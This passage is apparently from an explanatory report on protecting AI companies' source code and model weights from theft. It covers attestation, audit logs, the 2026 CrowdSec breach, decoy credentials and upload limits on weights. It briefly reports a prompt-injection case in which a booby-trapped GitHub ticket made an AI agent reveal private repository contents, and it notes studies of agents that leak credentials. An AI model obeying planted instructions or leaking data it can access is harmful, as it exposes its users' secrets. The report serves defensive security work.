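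Withholding keys can also stop legitimate work. If a company updates the firmware on 10,000 servers but forgets to update the reference values, all 10,000 will fail attestation. To avoid this kind of outage, a company might record failures without acting on them. The records preserve evidence, but an altered server keeps receiving keys until somebody reads the alert.

The random number proves that the TPM signed the report recently, but the boot measurements in it date from the server's last start. If the server has been running for 90 days, they describe the software it loaded 90 days ago.

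### Checking files while Linux runs

Linux can continue the record after startup through the kernel's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA). According to the documentation, *IMA and EVM Concepts*, IMA's first entry is a hash of the registers that hold the boot measurements, which ties the new record to the earlier one. When a program first opens a file covered by the company's policy, IMA hashes the file and extends another TPM register with the result.

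IMA can also refuse access to a file with the wrong hash or an invalid signature. Signatures give much better protection than stored hashes. If the policy relies on stored hashes and permits changes, the kernel updates the hash whenever someone edits the file, so an intruder with permission to edit a program can make the altered version pass the check. To forge a signature, the intruder would need the private signing key, which the company can keep on another machine.

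The check covers a file's contents but not its name. An intruder could rename the program that moves files to replace the one that deletes them, and the renamed program would still pass. The measurement log includes the name, so a remote verifier could notice the switch.

A file can also change after IMA has hashed it if one program has it open for writing while another reads it. IMA records these cases as violations, but they also occur in normal use, for example when someone reads a log that the system is still writing.

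These checks are unlikely to expose a stored copy of source code. A policy that covers only programs and system files would not include a compressed archive in a user's folder. If the policy covered every file, the archive's hash would appear in the log, but the verifier would have no reference value for it or for the thousands of legitimate documents around it.

### Attesting AI accelerators

Accelerators have their own firmware, so they need their own attestation. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of Nvidia's confidential computing, describes how this works on Nvidia's chips. Nvidia builds a secret identity key into each chip. When the chip starts, it combines this key with measurements of its firmware to create the key that signs its reports. The verifier checks a chain of five certificates that leads back to Nvidia, queries an Nvidia service to confirm that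 they are all still valid, and then examines the report. If everything passes, the user can set the accelerator to accept work.

The accelerator's report identifies its firmware and driver but not the training job or model it will run. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes a setup in which a separate report from the main processor covers the software loaded when the protected virtual machine started. The verifier needs both reports, because a company that checked only the accelerator might send its weights to a genuine chip attached to a compromised machine.

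Neither report shows where the hardware is. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes this gap and proposes identifying a chip by small differences in its memory timing, combined with evidence of its location on the network. The method needs no special hardware or manufacturer's key, so it could also work on consumer cards, which lack Nvidia's attestation.

### Signed changes and reproducible builds

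A matching hash shows that a computer loaded the approved program, but the program may already have been malicious when the company approved it. So the company also needs to protect the steps that turn a programmer's change into finished software.

Git, the system that most programmers use to track changes, identifies each commit by a hash that covers the files and the previous commit. Rewriting an old commit therefore changes the identifiers of all later ones. Programmers can also sign their commits. If the company accepts only signed changes, an intruder who has stolen a programmer's password but not the signing key cannot add code in that programmer's name. A dishonest programmer can still sign a malicious change, so the company also needs a second person to review each change.

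Even if every change to the source is legitimate, an intruder who controls the build server can insert code while the server turns the source into a finished program. The company might then sign the result without noticing. Reproducible builds, in which the same source and tools always produce exactly the same program, can expose this because two independent teams can build the program and compare the hashes. Ordinary builds often differ for harmless reasons, such as including the time or a folder name, and programmers have to remove these differences first. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues require reproducible builds for critical software at level 4.

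If the source itself contains malicious code, however, both teams will produce the same malicious program. This is a serious weakness because AI companies import a lot of outside source code. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite two examples. A coordinated effort compromised the compression library XZ Utils in 2024, and a malicious package replaced a component of a test version of PyTorch, a widely used AI library, and extracted sensitive data. At level 3, they want companies to review each outside component and lock it to an exact version, so that a later replacement does not enter the codebase unnoticed. Neither measure helps if the reviewer approves a version that already contains malicious code.

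Attestation would not catch such a program either, because the reference values would come from the malicious version. Fedorkow and colleagues warn that insider attacks on code and build systems are "particularly hard to spot".

### Approved software with known flaws

Secure Boot checks where a component came from, not whether it is safe. BootHole, a flaw in the Linux bootloader GRUB, let an attacker run any code at startup by giving the genuine bootloader a malformed configuration file, which left the bootloader's signature valid.

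The usual remedy for a flawed bootloader is to add the flawed versions to Secure Boot's list of forbidden components, but some computers did not have enough memory for the list. According to the NSA, this happened with BootHole on some older devices, and again with BlackLotus on many. In PKFail, manufacturers shipped computers with test certificates, and some of the test keys had become public. An attacker with the matching key could bypass Secure Boot without finding a flaw in any bootloader.

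A computer's own report of its Secure Boot status can also be wrong. Machines affected by BlackLotus reported Secure Boot as active even though Secure Boot had stopped enforcing the lists from the bootloader stage onwards. Measured boot should do better, because an old bootloader has a different hash from the current one even if both signatures are valid. A verifier that accepts only the current version would reject the old one.

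That list of accepted versions is hard to keep current. If a computer starts ten components in a fixed order and the company accepts three versions of each, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, acceptable final register values but only 30 acceptable component hashes. It is therefore much easier to check the entries in the log than to list every possible final value. Each old version the company still accepts may contain a flaw that an attacker can use, but rejecting old versions immediately would lock out machines that have not finished updating.

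The hash function also has to be secure. The older TPM 1.2 uses only SHA-1, and researchers have found ways to create two different inputs with the same SHA-1 hash. An attacker might use this to prepare a harmless component and a malicious one with the same hash. Fedorkow and colleagues recommend TPM 2.0, which supports SHA-256.

### Changes in memory after measurement

An intruder who exploits a flaw in a running kernel can alter it in memory without changing any file, so the boot measurements and IMA's record of the file remain correct. The IMA documentation explicitly excludes these attacks, and Fedorkow and colleagues leave continuous checks of running memory to other researchers because they make the problem much larger. openEuler, a version of Linux, stores its reference hashes in kernel memory, and its documentation, *Kernel Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA)*, adds that an intruder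 must not be able to alter that memory.

Measured boot still makes such an intrusion harder to sustain. A change that exists only in memory disappears when the computer restarts. To keep access after a restart, the intruder has to store something that runs at the next start, and a complete set of measurements would record it. Regular restarts therefore limit how long an intruder can stay without either breaking in again or leaving a trace. These have to be full restarts, because Linux can also load a new kernel without going through the firmware, which neither clears the TPM's registers nor reruns the trusted first code.

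A disk scan between restarts could miss malware such as Firestarter, which keeps a copy on the disk only while the firewall restarts. Measurements during startup should record the malware if they cover every program the firewall runs at that point.

### Trust in the manufacturer

Every attestation report relies on the manufacturer having put a genuine secret key in the chip and kept it secret. Some manufacturers generate the key outside the device and copy it in. Birkholz and colleagues note that the key must be unencrypted at some point during this process, when its protection can range from a secure area inside a chip to a building with locked doors. A thief who copied keys at the factory could forge reports for machines the manufacturer had never seen. Researchers have also extracted signing keys from finished processors in attacks on trusted execution environments.

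Someone can also tamper with the equipment on its way to the customer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reports from 2015 that an NSA unit had intercepted network devices bound for Syria's state telecommunications company and implanted malware in them. If the malware changed the measured firmware, attestation could reveal it. But an extra chip that recorded data passing through the device might not change any of the measurements.

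Companies can find some of these additions only by looking for them. At level 3, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend periodically choosing sensitive devices for a thorough inspection, including taking them apart where appropriate. Level 4 adds independent verification of the hardware supply chain. These measures are expensive, and the cloud provider would have to carry them out on rented servers.

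### Restoring a compromised host

When a check fails, the company has to find out whether the change extends beyond the disk, because reinstalling the operating system would not remove changes stored elsewhere.

| What the attacker changed | What usually restores it |
|---|---|
| Programs, drivers or the kernel | Erasing the disk and installing from a trusted source |
| The bootloader | Erasing the whole disk, including the boot partition, and restoring the Secure Boot settings |
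| Firmware on the motherboard | Rewriting the chip from a protected copy, or replacing the board |
| Firmware in a disk, network card or other component | The manufacturer's update if there is one, or replacing the component |
| The hardware itself | Replacing the affected equipment |

Reinstalling is enough if the intruder had only an ordinary account and did not gain further rights. An intruder with administrator rights may have reached the firmware, so the company should check it before returning the machine to use. The installation files must come from outside the compromised system, and a backup made after the break-in may contain the malware. If the Secure Boot settings are incorrect, the NSA recommends restoring the factory certificates and then turning enforcement back on. The company also has to block the old bootloader that let the attacker in, or the same attack will work again.

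Altered firmware is harder to remove because it may control the process that would replace it. It could report a successful update while leaving itself in place. *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines* (Regenscheid, 2018), published by the US standards agency NIST, therefore sets out requirements for recovery as well as for protection and detection. If a firmware check fails, systems that take this approach stop the computer from starting and restore the firmware from a protected copy, according to Electronic Design's *Secure Tomorrow’s Data Centers with Platform Firmware Resiliency*.

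Buyers need to check that a product includes this last step. According to the firmware company AMI, the guidelines call a computer "protected" if it guards its firmware against unauthorised changes, even if it cannot fully restore the firmware. A "recoverable" computer can detect damage and repair it, and a "resilient" one meets all the requirements.

A computer also contains several separate pieces of firmware. TechTarget gives the example of a hard disk controller, which may have its own processor and need its own means of recovery. Restoring the motherboard's firmware would not remove malware from the controller. Not every manufacturer supplies firmware updates. If investigators cannot read or rewrite the firmware in a suspect component, replacing it is safer. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues go further at level 4 by giving hardware in critical environments a short planned life, so that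 the company replaces it even without evidence of an attack.

A customer renting a server can erase a virtual machine and start another in minutes, but only the provider can restore the physical server's firmware. If the customer leaves without reporting the problem and the provider does not check the firmware, the next customer may receive the same compromised server.

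## Recording access, spotting theft and responding

Copying leaves the code unchanged, so a company has to rely on audit logs to detect a theft. These logs record who did what to which data, and when. They can lower the fourth probability in the scenario, that nobody notices the theft before the thief uses the copy, but only if they record the theft and somebody reads them in time.

### What the logs have to include

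When a programmer copies a repository with Git, the server sends all the files and their history at once. The programmer can then read and search the copy offline without the server recording it. The theft of a whole repository may therefore appear in the log as a single event, much like the one recorded when a new employee copies the repository to start work. To tell them apart, the company needs to know how many repositories the account copied, how quickly, from which device and with which credential.

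| Event to record | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a repository | An account copying projects its owner has never worked on | Someone photographing code on a screen |
| Bulk download | An unusual number of files or amount of data | A thief who takes a few files a day |
| Use of an access token | A token used from an unfamiliar address, or after its owner has left | A token used from the owner's own infected laptop |
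| Login from a new device | Someone using a stolen password | Someone controlling a device the company already knows |
| Query to an internal AI assistant | Someone gathering details of another team's project | Questions that resemble ordinary work |

An access token is a string of characters that lets a program act for a user without a password or a second proof of identity. One account may have a dozen tokens, so the access log has to record which token was used as well as which account. *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign* (Zorz, 2026) describes how attackers used stolen tokens to extract passwords and keys from private repositories. GitHub holds some suspicious automated jobs until a person approves them, but not in private repositories.

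Queries to AI assistants are a newer gap. In June 2026, GitHub introduced a feature that lets AI agents answer tickets (requests or fault reports from users). Baba Aissa (2026) reported in *« Les garde-fous de GitHub ne fonctionnaient pas comme prévu »* that researchers had found that a booby-trapped ticket could make such an agent reveal the contents of private repositories to someone who had not logged in. A log that named only the agent would show it opening files it was allowed to open, so a useful log would also include the request, who made it and what the agent answered. Such a log describes what everyone is working on, so the company has to guard it as carefully as the code.

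### Protecting the log from the thief

An intruder with administrator rights on a server can delete its log or remove the incriminating lines, so the server should send each entry to a separate machine immediately. That machine should allow new entries but not changes or deletions, even by the server's own administrators. Suppose a server sends its log only once an hour. A thief who needs nine minutes and starts at a random time has an 85 per cent chance of finishing before the next transfer, and can then erase the record.

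A hash chain makes later changes to the log detectable. The logging program stores a hash with each entry, which it calculates from the entry and the previous hash:

h_i = H(h_(i−1) || entry_i)

Each hash depends on everything before it, as in a TPM register. If an intruder deletes entry 600 from a log of 1,000, anyone who recalculates the hashes will get different ones from that point on.

However, the intruder can also recalculate all the later hashes to fit the edited log. The company can detect this only if it has kept one of the original hashes somewhere the intruder cannot reach. If it had saved the hash of entry 800 on another machine, the intruder could rewrite the last 200 entries unnoticed but not the first 800. Saving one SHA-256 hash a minute takes only about 46 kilobytes a day, so a company has little reason to save them less often.

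A hash chain cannot reveal an event that was never logged. If an intruder turns off logging before copying the code and turns it on again afterwards, the entries on either side of the gap still form a valid chain. If every server logged a routine message each minute, the missing messages would reveal the gap. They would not reveal a rootkit that suppressed only the entries about copying, but the company might detect one by comparing the server's log with a count of outgoing data from separate network equipment.

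### The 117 days at CrowdSec

CrowdSec, a French security company, did not notice the theft of its private code for almost four months. The Hacker News' *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub* (2026) traces the theft to malicious versions of TanStack, a set of software packages for building websites. These versions stole the credentials on the laptop of an employee who had just left the company.

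| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the copy |
|---|---|---|
| 11 May | Attackers publish 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages | – |
| 22 May | Someone uses a token from the former employee's account to copy about 170 private repositories within nine minutes | 0 |
| 25 May | CrowdSec removes the account from its GitHub organisation, unaware of the copy | 3 |
| 17 August | Someone tries to use a credential found in the stolen code | 87 |
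| 16 September | The code appears on a forum, and outsiders alert CrowdSec | 117 |

CrowdSec had removed the employee's other access but left his GitHub account open so he could finish some work. The same malicious packages also affected AI companies. Mistral said a developer's device was involved, and OpenAI said attackers had used two employees' devices to reach a limited set of its internal repositories.

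An alert for bulk copying could have saved the most time. The thief copied about 19 repositories a minute, so a rule that allowed 20 an hour would have raised an alert in the second minute. The rule would need to exempt backup programs and build servers, which also copy this quickly, but not former employees.

The alert would have needed a record of the copying, though. According to The Hacker News, the token had left no trace in the GitHub logs that CrowdSec could check, and GitHub's support staff had to trace its history. CrowdSec's logs may never have included the copying, in which case no alert based on them could have worked. Or the entries may have expired during the four months, in which case CrowdSec could have kept them by sending each one to its own storage.

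CrowdSec had two later chances to discover the theft. The first was on 25 May, when it removed the account. If a record of the account's recent activity was available then, checking it before the removal would have cut the delay to three days. The second was on 17 August, when there was an attempt involving a credential for one of Amazon's messaging services. CrowdSec evidently had some record of the attempt, since it later reported the date, but no alert led it to the theft. Noticing the attempt would have cut the delay only to 87 days.

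A time limit might have prevented the theft. Jen Waltz, a security consultant quoted in TechTarget's *CrowdSec breach exposes security blind spots in developer access* (2026), advises that exceptions like this one expire automatically, cover only specific repositories and have a named owner. If the exception had covered only the repositories the employee needed, for example three, the thief could have taken only those three instead of 170.

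### Monitoring behaviour and scanning content

A fixed limit does not suit every job, so many companies also use software that estimates what is normal for each person, or for people with similar jobs, and flags departures from it. A programmer who usually copies two repositories a week and suddenly copies 40 would stand out, but one who takes slightly more than usual every day may not. Linwei Ding, for example, took an average of fewer than four documents a day from Google. The software is more likely to detect slow theft like this if it also counts how many different projects each person has opened over a year.

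*OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) tested ten language models as detectors on artificial records from a simulated company. The records covered 51 days and three problem employees, and 96.4 per cent of the records were harmless. One employee gathered files, compressed them into an archive and moved the archive to removable storage or a cloud folder, doing each step on a different day. A detector given only one week of records at a time could miss the connection between these steps, but all ten models found it when given the employee's full history. This is a good reason to keep logs for longer than a few weeks.

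Before anyone had done anything wrong, eight of the models each flagged one of the 48 innocent employees, while the worst model flagged 39. Yet the worst model's final verdicts were as accurate as those of seven others, so a buyer who compared only final verdicts would not know that it was sending most of the innocent employees to the investigators. The test used models available in March 2026, so current ones may do better.

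Results from real companies are scarcer and measure different things. *RedChronos* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu in which several language models vote on whether a log entry is malicious. The votes of models that performed better in earlier tests count for more. The system reduced manual log review by about 90 per cent, but that figure does not measure how many thieves it missed.

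*ADR* (2026), a study of a system that monitors employees' AI agents, comes closer to measuring accuracy. Of the sessions the system sent to human analysts, 34 per cent contained a real problem, most often an exposed credential. Another 17 per cent were accurate alerts about harmless activity, such as the company's own security tests, and 49 per cent were false alarms. Many of the false alarms came from agents analysing large codebases. This makes code theft harder to detect, because an honest programmer's agent also reads a lot of code.

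Published accuracy figures can be too high because the usual test data may be too easy. Flynt notes that existing methods scored 0.99 out of 1 on the field's standard artificial dataset but 0.83 on a newer one. The score combines the share of threats caught with the share of alerts that were correct. Researchers also sometimes tune a detector on the data they later use to test it. *Where the Numbers Come From* (2026), which audited the code of published intrusion detectors, found that one program kept retraining its detector until the detector caught more than 80 per cent of the attacks in the test data and more than 70 per cent of its alerts were correct.

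Data-loss prevention software examines the content of files rather than people's behaviour. To recognise a document that someone has altered or converted, it can split the text into overlapping runs of, say, eight words and compare each run's hash with the hashes of runs from confidential files. Pasting the text into a new document, as Ding did, leaves these runs intact. If a thief changes every twentieth word, 60 per cent of the runs still match, but if they change every eighth word, none do.

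A program can rename every variable in a codebase in seconds, so a thief who expects this check can defeat it. Encrypting the files before sending them is easier still. Data-loss prevention software can block encrypted files it cannot read, but some of them will be legitimate. The software is therefore most useful against careless employees and thieves who do not know how it works.

### Decoys

A decoy, or canary, is a fake file, repository or credential that nobody needs for their work. Any use of it is suspicious, so it usually causes fewer false alarms than software that has to look for suspicious activity in real work. Someone who copies every repository an account can open will also copy any decoys among them. A decoy credential can raise an alert when somebody tries to log in with it, even after the code has left the company.

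*Caught in the Act(ivation)*, a study of AI agents that leak credentials, gives a formula for the chance of detection. If a thief picks one credential at random from m real ones and k decoys, and the alarm fails with probability β, the chance of detecting the thief is

k / (m + k) × (1 − β)

With 20 real credentials, five decoys and a perfect alarm, a thief who tries one credential at random has a 20 per cent chance of being detected. A thief who tries ten different credentials has a 94 per cent chance of using at least one decoy. But *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) warns that the chance of choosing a decoy can fall sharply if the thief can tell which credentials are real. For example, a credential that the company's programs use every day is unlikely to be fake.

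Decoys therefore have to be convincing. In *PHANTOM* (2026), Weinberg generated 32 decoy credentials that included an organisation's own service names and web addresses, and compared them with 32 generic ones. Three simulated scanners flagged the tailored decoys as fake with an average probability of 13 per cent, against 39 per cent for the generic ones. Weinberg also reports that "human acceptance" rose from 6 to 100 per cent, but a formula produced those scores and no people took part.

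CrowdSec already used canaries in its lists of malicious internet addresses to catch businesses that redistribute the lists without permission, according to an October post by CrowdSec (2026). A decoy credential in its private code might have raised an alarm by 17 August, when someone tried a real one. A decoy repository could have done so on 22 May, but only if GitHub had reported the copying to CrowdSec. The decoy credential's alarm would have come from the service it appeared to unlock, so CrowdSec would not have needed GitHub's logs.

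Innocent people also stumble on decoys, so a company may wait for a second or third contact before acting. *When Suspicion Adds Up* (Mehrani, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this choice. With the same decoys and monitoring period, waiting for a third contact never increases the number of false accusations. But it makes thieves harder to catch, so the company may have to add decoys or monitor for longer. In one scenario where the company had to catch at least 99 per cent of thieves, the chance of flagging an innocent employee was 14 per cent with a two-contact rule and 22 per cent with a three-contact rule. These figures depend on assumed contact rates, not observations of real employees.

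### Five thousand employees and two thieves

Thieves, like rootkits, are rare, so even a seemingly accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, two of whom are thieves. Its detector catches 90 per cent of thieves and flags 1 per cent of innocent employees. On average, it will flag 1.8 thieves and about 50 innocent employees, so a flagged employee has a 3.5 per cent chance of being a thief.

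The company can improve these odds by combining signals. Suppose it has three detectors with the same accuracy, based on bulk copying, unfamiliar devices and decoys, and their errors are independent.

| Rule for flagging someone | Thieves flagged | Innocent people flagged | Chance that a flagged person is a thief |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | 1.8 | 50 | 3.5% |
| Two detectors, both must agree | 1.62 | 0.5 | 76% |
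| Three detectors, any two must agree | 1.94 | 1.5 | 57% |
| Three detectors, all must agree | 1.46 | 0.005 | 99.7% |

Requiring two detectors to agree removes 99 per cent of false alarms but misses more thieves. Flagging anyone picked out by at least two of three detectors catches more thieves than a single detector and flags only one or two innocent people. This rule might suit an employer that plans to question people discreetly, but one that plans to dismiss them should want all three detectors to agree and a human to investigate.

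The detectors' errors are rarely independent. For example, a programmer who has just received a new laptop will use an unfamiliar device and copy many repositories on the same day. If 30 per cent of the innocent people flagged by one detector are also flagged by another, requiring both to agree leaves 15 false alarms, and the chance that a flagged person is a thief is about 10 per cent, compared with 76 per cent if the errors were independent. Signals from different sources, such as a decoy and a badge reader, are more likely to be independent than two measures of the same download.

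The burden also depends on how often the company runs the test. Fifty false alarms per run are manageable if the test is run once a year, but weekly runs would produce 2,600 a year. A detector with a much worse error rate can be practical if it has less to check. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes one that looked for malicious code in the 584 outside Python packages a software company used. In an earlier test at the same setting, it had caught 90 per cent of malicious packages and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of harmless ones. It gave the company only 1.24 false alarms a day, which an engineer could check in a few minutes.

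Analysts who receive too many false alarms often add exceptions to the rules that cause them. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) found that these exceptions accumulate and persist in sets of detection rules. Each exception may be sensible when an analyst adds it, but if the company exempts its backup program from the rule against bulk copying and never reviews the exemption, a thief who takes over the backup program's account can copy everything without triggering an alert.

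### Privacy, trust and unfair suspicion

Monitoring can reveal a lot about employees that is unrelated to theft, including their health, private messages and union activity. A company can avoid much of this by recording what people do with the code instead of everything they type. It can also replace names with numbers until an alert justifies an investigation, delete old records on a fixed schedule and log every search that investigators make. Some conflict between privacy and detection remains, because a slow theft is visible only in records that cover many months.

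Another objection is that researchers who feel watched will trust the company less, and may leave or start working on systems it does not monitor. This is a serious problem for AI companies, whose most valuable staff can easily find other jobs. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues introduce insider-threat programmes at level 3, which they think ordinary companies can probably reach, and warn that the tension between security and productivity becomes acute at levels 4 and 5. Employees are more likely to accept monitoring if they know what the company records and can challenge mistakes.

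Good records can also clear an innocent employee. In Flynt's simulation, a thief telephoned a colleague, Chris, and then logged in to Chris's account. All ten models linked the call to the login, but eight still classed Chris as suspicious or a likely threat. The other two detected that he had been working normally on his usual device while someone else used his account from an unfamiliar one. Without records of both sessions, Chris would have struggled to prove his innocence.

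A company chooses how many innocent people it is willing to accuse, although its managers may not realise it. Mehrani and colleagues varied the weight given to a false accusation relative to an undetected thief. When false accusations carried more weight, the best plan in one scenario used a single decoy, caught 82 per cent of thieves and flagged 3 per cent of innocent staff. When undetected thieves carried more weight, the best plan used ten decoys and caught nearly every thief, but also flagged 58 per cent of innocent staff. A company that ignores its employees' interests will tend towards the second plan.

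Foreign-born employees have particular reason to worry, because the two most prominent prosecutions of AI company insiders involve a Chinese and a Saudi national, which may tempt employers to treat birthplace as a warning sign. Birthplace is very poor evidence of theft. Suppose that 2,000 of the 5,000 employees were born abroad and, to take an extreme case, that both thieves are among them. A randomly chosen foreign-born employee would still have a 99.9 per cent chance of being innocent. Knowing that someone was born abroad would multiply the odds that they are a thief by 2.5, whereas an alert from the detector multiplies them by 90.

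Such suspicion can also appear to confirm itself. If foreign-born and other employees steal at the same rate, but the company examines the foreign-born ones twice as often, it will probably catch a larger share of the foreign-born thieves, and managers may take this as proof that they were right. When an intruder uses a stolen account, investigators can't learn anything about the thief from the account holder's birthplace.

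The best argument on the other side is that some governments put pressure on people through relatives who still live in the country. The danger is real, but the company is more likely to hear about threats if employees can report them in confidence without losing their jobs. Employees are unlikely to do so if the company already treats them as suspects. Employers can base extra checks on what a job gives access to, so that everyone who can read the most valuable code goes through the same ones. Even neutral rules can have unequal effects. For example, the travel restrictions on researchers that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider for the highest levels would be hardest on those with family abroad.

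### Responding to a theft

Once a company has good evidence of a theft, it has to stop the thief from taking more. Disabling the employee's main account may not be enough, because tokens and keys can keep working afterwards. Waltz advises companies to cancel active sessions, tokens and keys first, and remove the account last.

The TanStack malware made revoking a stolen token riskier. On some machines it installed a program that checked every 60 seconds whether a stolen GitHub token still worked, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*. If the token had been revoked, the program could try to erase the user's home folder, and much of the evidence with it. The program stopped by itself after 24 hours, but waiting that long would have left the thief with a working token. A company that finds this program should probably switch off the infected machine,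 even though this loses the contents of its memory, and then revoke the token from another computer within minutes.

Investigators then need to preserve the evidence. They should copy the relevant logs and disks, record a hash of each copy so they can later prove nobody has altered it, and note everyone who handles it. They should also contact outside services immediately, because those services may delete records on their own schedule. If the suspect is an employee, the company may want to do all this before confronting them, so the employee has less chance to destroy copies at home.

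Replacing passwords, keys and tokens is often the largest task. The company has to replace every secret in the stolen code, including those programmers deleted years ago, because Git keeps old versions. It also has to replace any credentials the thief could have reached from the infected machine. In May 2026, a GitHub employee installed a malicious version of a programming tool, and attackers copied about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories. The tool could steal cloud credentials, GitHub tokens and the contents of a password manager, according to Help Net Security's *GitHub, Grafana Labs breaches traced back to TanStack supply chain compromise* (2026). GitHub isolated the machine and replaced the most dangerous credentials first, according to Protos' *GitHub breach traced to poisoned VS Code extension*.

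Attackers may need only one overlooked token to steal a company's code. The software company Grafana Labs detected the TanStack attack on the day it began and quickly replaced many of its tokens, but it missed one, which attackers used to steal its code. If a company has 200 tokens and a 1 per cent chance of overlooking each, it has an 87 per cent chance of missing at least one. An automatically maintained list of every token would help more than asking staff to be careful.

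Many organisations do not replace leaked secrets. *Hundreds of Leaked GitHub App Keys Still Authenticate* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company GitGuardian found 474 leaked keys for GitHub apps that still worked, some with administrator access. *500,000 Active Credentials Left Exposed on GitHub* (Arghire, 2026) reports that more than half a million working credentials were in public repositories, and that about 200,000 of them had appeared after GitHub began blocking such uploads by default. By contrast, CrowdSec knows of only one credential in its stolen code that was usable from the internet, and that credential could only publish messages to a single channel.

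The company also has to estimate what the thief took. This is at most everything the account could read and, if the logs are reliable, at least what they show was copied. If the code later appears in public, the thief can't have finished copying it before the date of its newest commit. For an AI company, the number of repositories stolen is a poor guide to the value of what it lost.

Early estimates of what leaked are often wrong. In its first statement, on 17 September, CrowdSec (2026) said that no client data or names had leaked. A day later, the company reported that the code contained the email addresses of 83 users and the names and email addresses of 51 potential investors. CrowdSec had reasonably begun by searching for credentials that would let the thief gain further access, but it should have described the rest of its findings as provisional.

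### Why a copy cannot be recalled

Unlike a stolen painting, source code can be returned while the thief keeps copies. Nobody can prove that no copies are left, because finding one disk empty doesn't rule out copies elsewhere. The group that stole GitHub's repositories offered them for at least $50,000 and promised to "shred" its own copy after the sale, but a buyer would have no way to check. A victim who pays to stop a release also has only the thief's promise. Grafana refused to pay the people who threatened to release its code.

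A failed sale doesn't make the owner safer. The hackers who stole Mistral's code asked $25,000 for it in May and threatened to publish it for free if nobody bought it within a week. When a different account offered Mistral's code in September, Amir noted that at least four repository names matched the earlier list. The new seller may have been a buyer, a partner of the original thieves or a swindler with nothing to sell. CrowdSec's code became available for free after four months.

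The company can make the copy less useful by replacing the secrets in the code and repairing flaws that the thief might find there. CrowdSec's leaked code revealed how many reports its system needs before it blocks an internet address, but CrowdSec can change those numbers. An AI company has no equivalent remedy for a stolen training technique, because the thief would still have the technique even if the company stopped using it.

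## Limiting and checking the data that leaves

A company that has failed to stop or notice the copying of its data may still be able to slow the copy's departure. An egress limit caps how much data may leave a protected network in a given time. A thief who has to send the copy through that network needs at least

time = size of the copy / permitted rate

*Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* (2026) gives the example of a single wire that lets a processor send out at most 100 gigabytes a day, even if someone has full control of the processor. At that rate, two terabytes of model weights would take 20 days to send, but five gigabytes of source code would take 72 minutes, and 20 megabytes would take 17 seconds.

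The limit works without anyone having to recognise the stolen data, so encrypting the copy doesn't help the thief.

### Why the limit suits model weights

In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Greenblatt (2024) argued that the size of model weights gives their defenders an advantage that people protecting emails or source code don't have. He thought there was about a 25 per cent chance that an upload limit could cheaply stop attackers from taking the weights without physically entering the data centre, and about a 60 per cent chance that restricting uploads would be useful even without such a guarantee. These were rough guesses, and he said he was not a security expert.

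A limit on outgoing data also works better for weights than for source code. A company can keep weights on a few servers and measure all the data that crosses one boundary, but source code is spread over many programmers' laptops, so there is no single place to measure what leaves.

A limit at one site is also less useful if other sites hold the same data. Suppose ten data centres each have a copy of a one-terabyte model and are each allowed to send out 100 gigabytes a day. A thief who controls all ten can take a different tenth of the model from each and finish in one day, rather than the ten days it would take from a single centre.

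*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for defending AI systems against the most capable states, proposes keeping the weights in "weight enclaves". Each enclave is an isolated group of servers in a single building, with a physical limit on how fast data can leave. The limit is meant to keep the weights inside even if every other defence fails. This is a good reason to build it into separate hardware, because an intruder with administrator rights could remove a limit set by software on the servers.

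Staff would have to move anything larger on encrypted drives. This could be a serious burden for companies that train a model across several sites, because the sites exchange large amounts of data during training. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that such training may be infeasible under the limit. They speculate that, for some kinds of training, sites might instead exchange updates once a day on drives carried between them.

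A limit on outgoing data also doesn't stop an intruder from using the model where it is. Greenblatt noted that someone who has taken over the data centre could run the model there without monitoring. He thought this was probably much less bad than losing the weights but could still cause serious problems.

### How low the limit can go

A company that sells access to a model can't set its limit on outgoing data below the amount its customers need. *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights* estimates that OpenAI produces about one terabyte of text a day. If one site sent all of that text, its limit would have to be at least a terabyte a day, and a thief who used the whole limit could take a one-terabyte model in a day.

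Greenblatt argued that the balance between the size of a model's output and the size of its weights could be better for a developer's largest models. He imagined a future model with 100 terabytes of weights that writes a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of the world's eight billion people, or 800 trillion tokens in total. Compressed to 0.1 bits per token, which he called optimistic, the books would take up ten terabytes, a tenth of the size of the weights.

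He later added that the strategy looked somewhat less compelling because developers, particularly OpenAI, had moved towards smaller models. Under the same limit on outgoing data, a model a tenth of the size can be copied out in a tenth of the time. Models that reason at length before answering partly offset this, because users usually don't need to receive the reasoning.

To compress the text that far, the company would place a weaker model, whose theft would matter less, outside the protected network. The weaker model predicts what the stronger model will write, and the protected server sends only the information needed to correct the predictions. The server sends less data when the text is more predictable.

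Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) tested this idea and more radical ones in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*. Adapting the predicting model to the topic of the conversation halved the number of bits needed to reproduce a response exactly. A company that did this could halve its limit without turning away any customers, which would double the time a theft takes. Asking the stronger model to rewrite its answers as briefly as possible also roughly halved the data, but users would then receive a different text.

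In the most extreme version, a small model writes the answer and sends the large model ten yes-or-no questions about it. Only the ten one-bit replies leave the protected network. A full answer to one of the competition mathematics problems in the test would have taken about 18,000 bits.

The researchers tested the small model on problems it had got wrong but a larger model could solve. After the ten replies, the small model corrected 23 to 72 per cent of these on the easier tests and 7 to 38 per cent on the harder ones. On most of the easier tests, it did nearly as well when it answered its own questions. Much of the improvement therefore came from checking its work rather than from the large model's knowledge.

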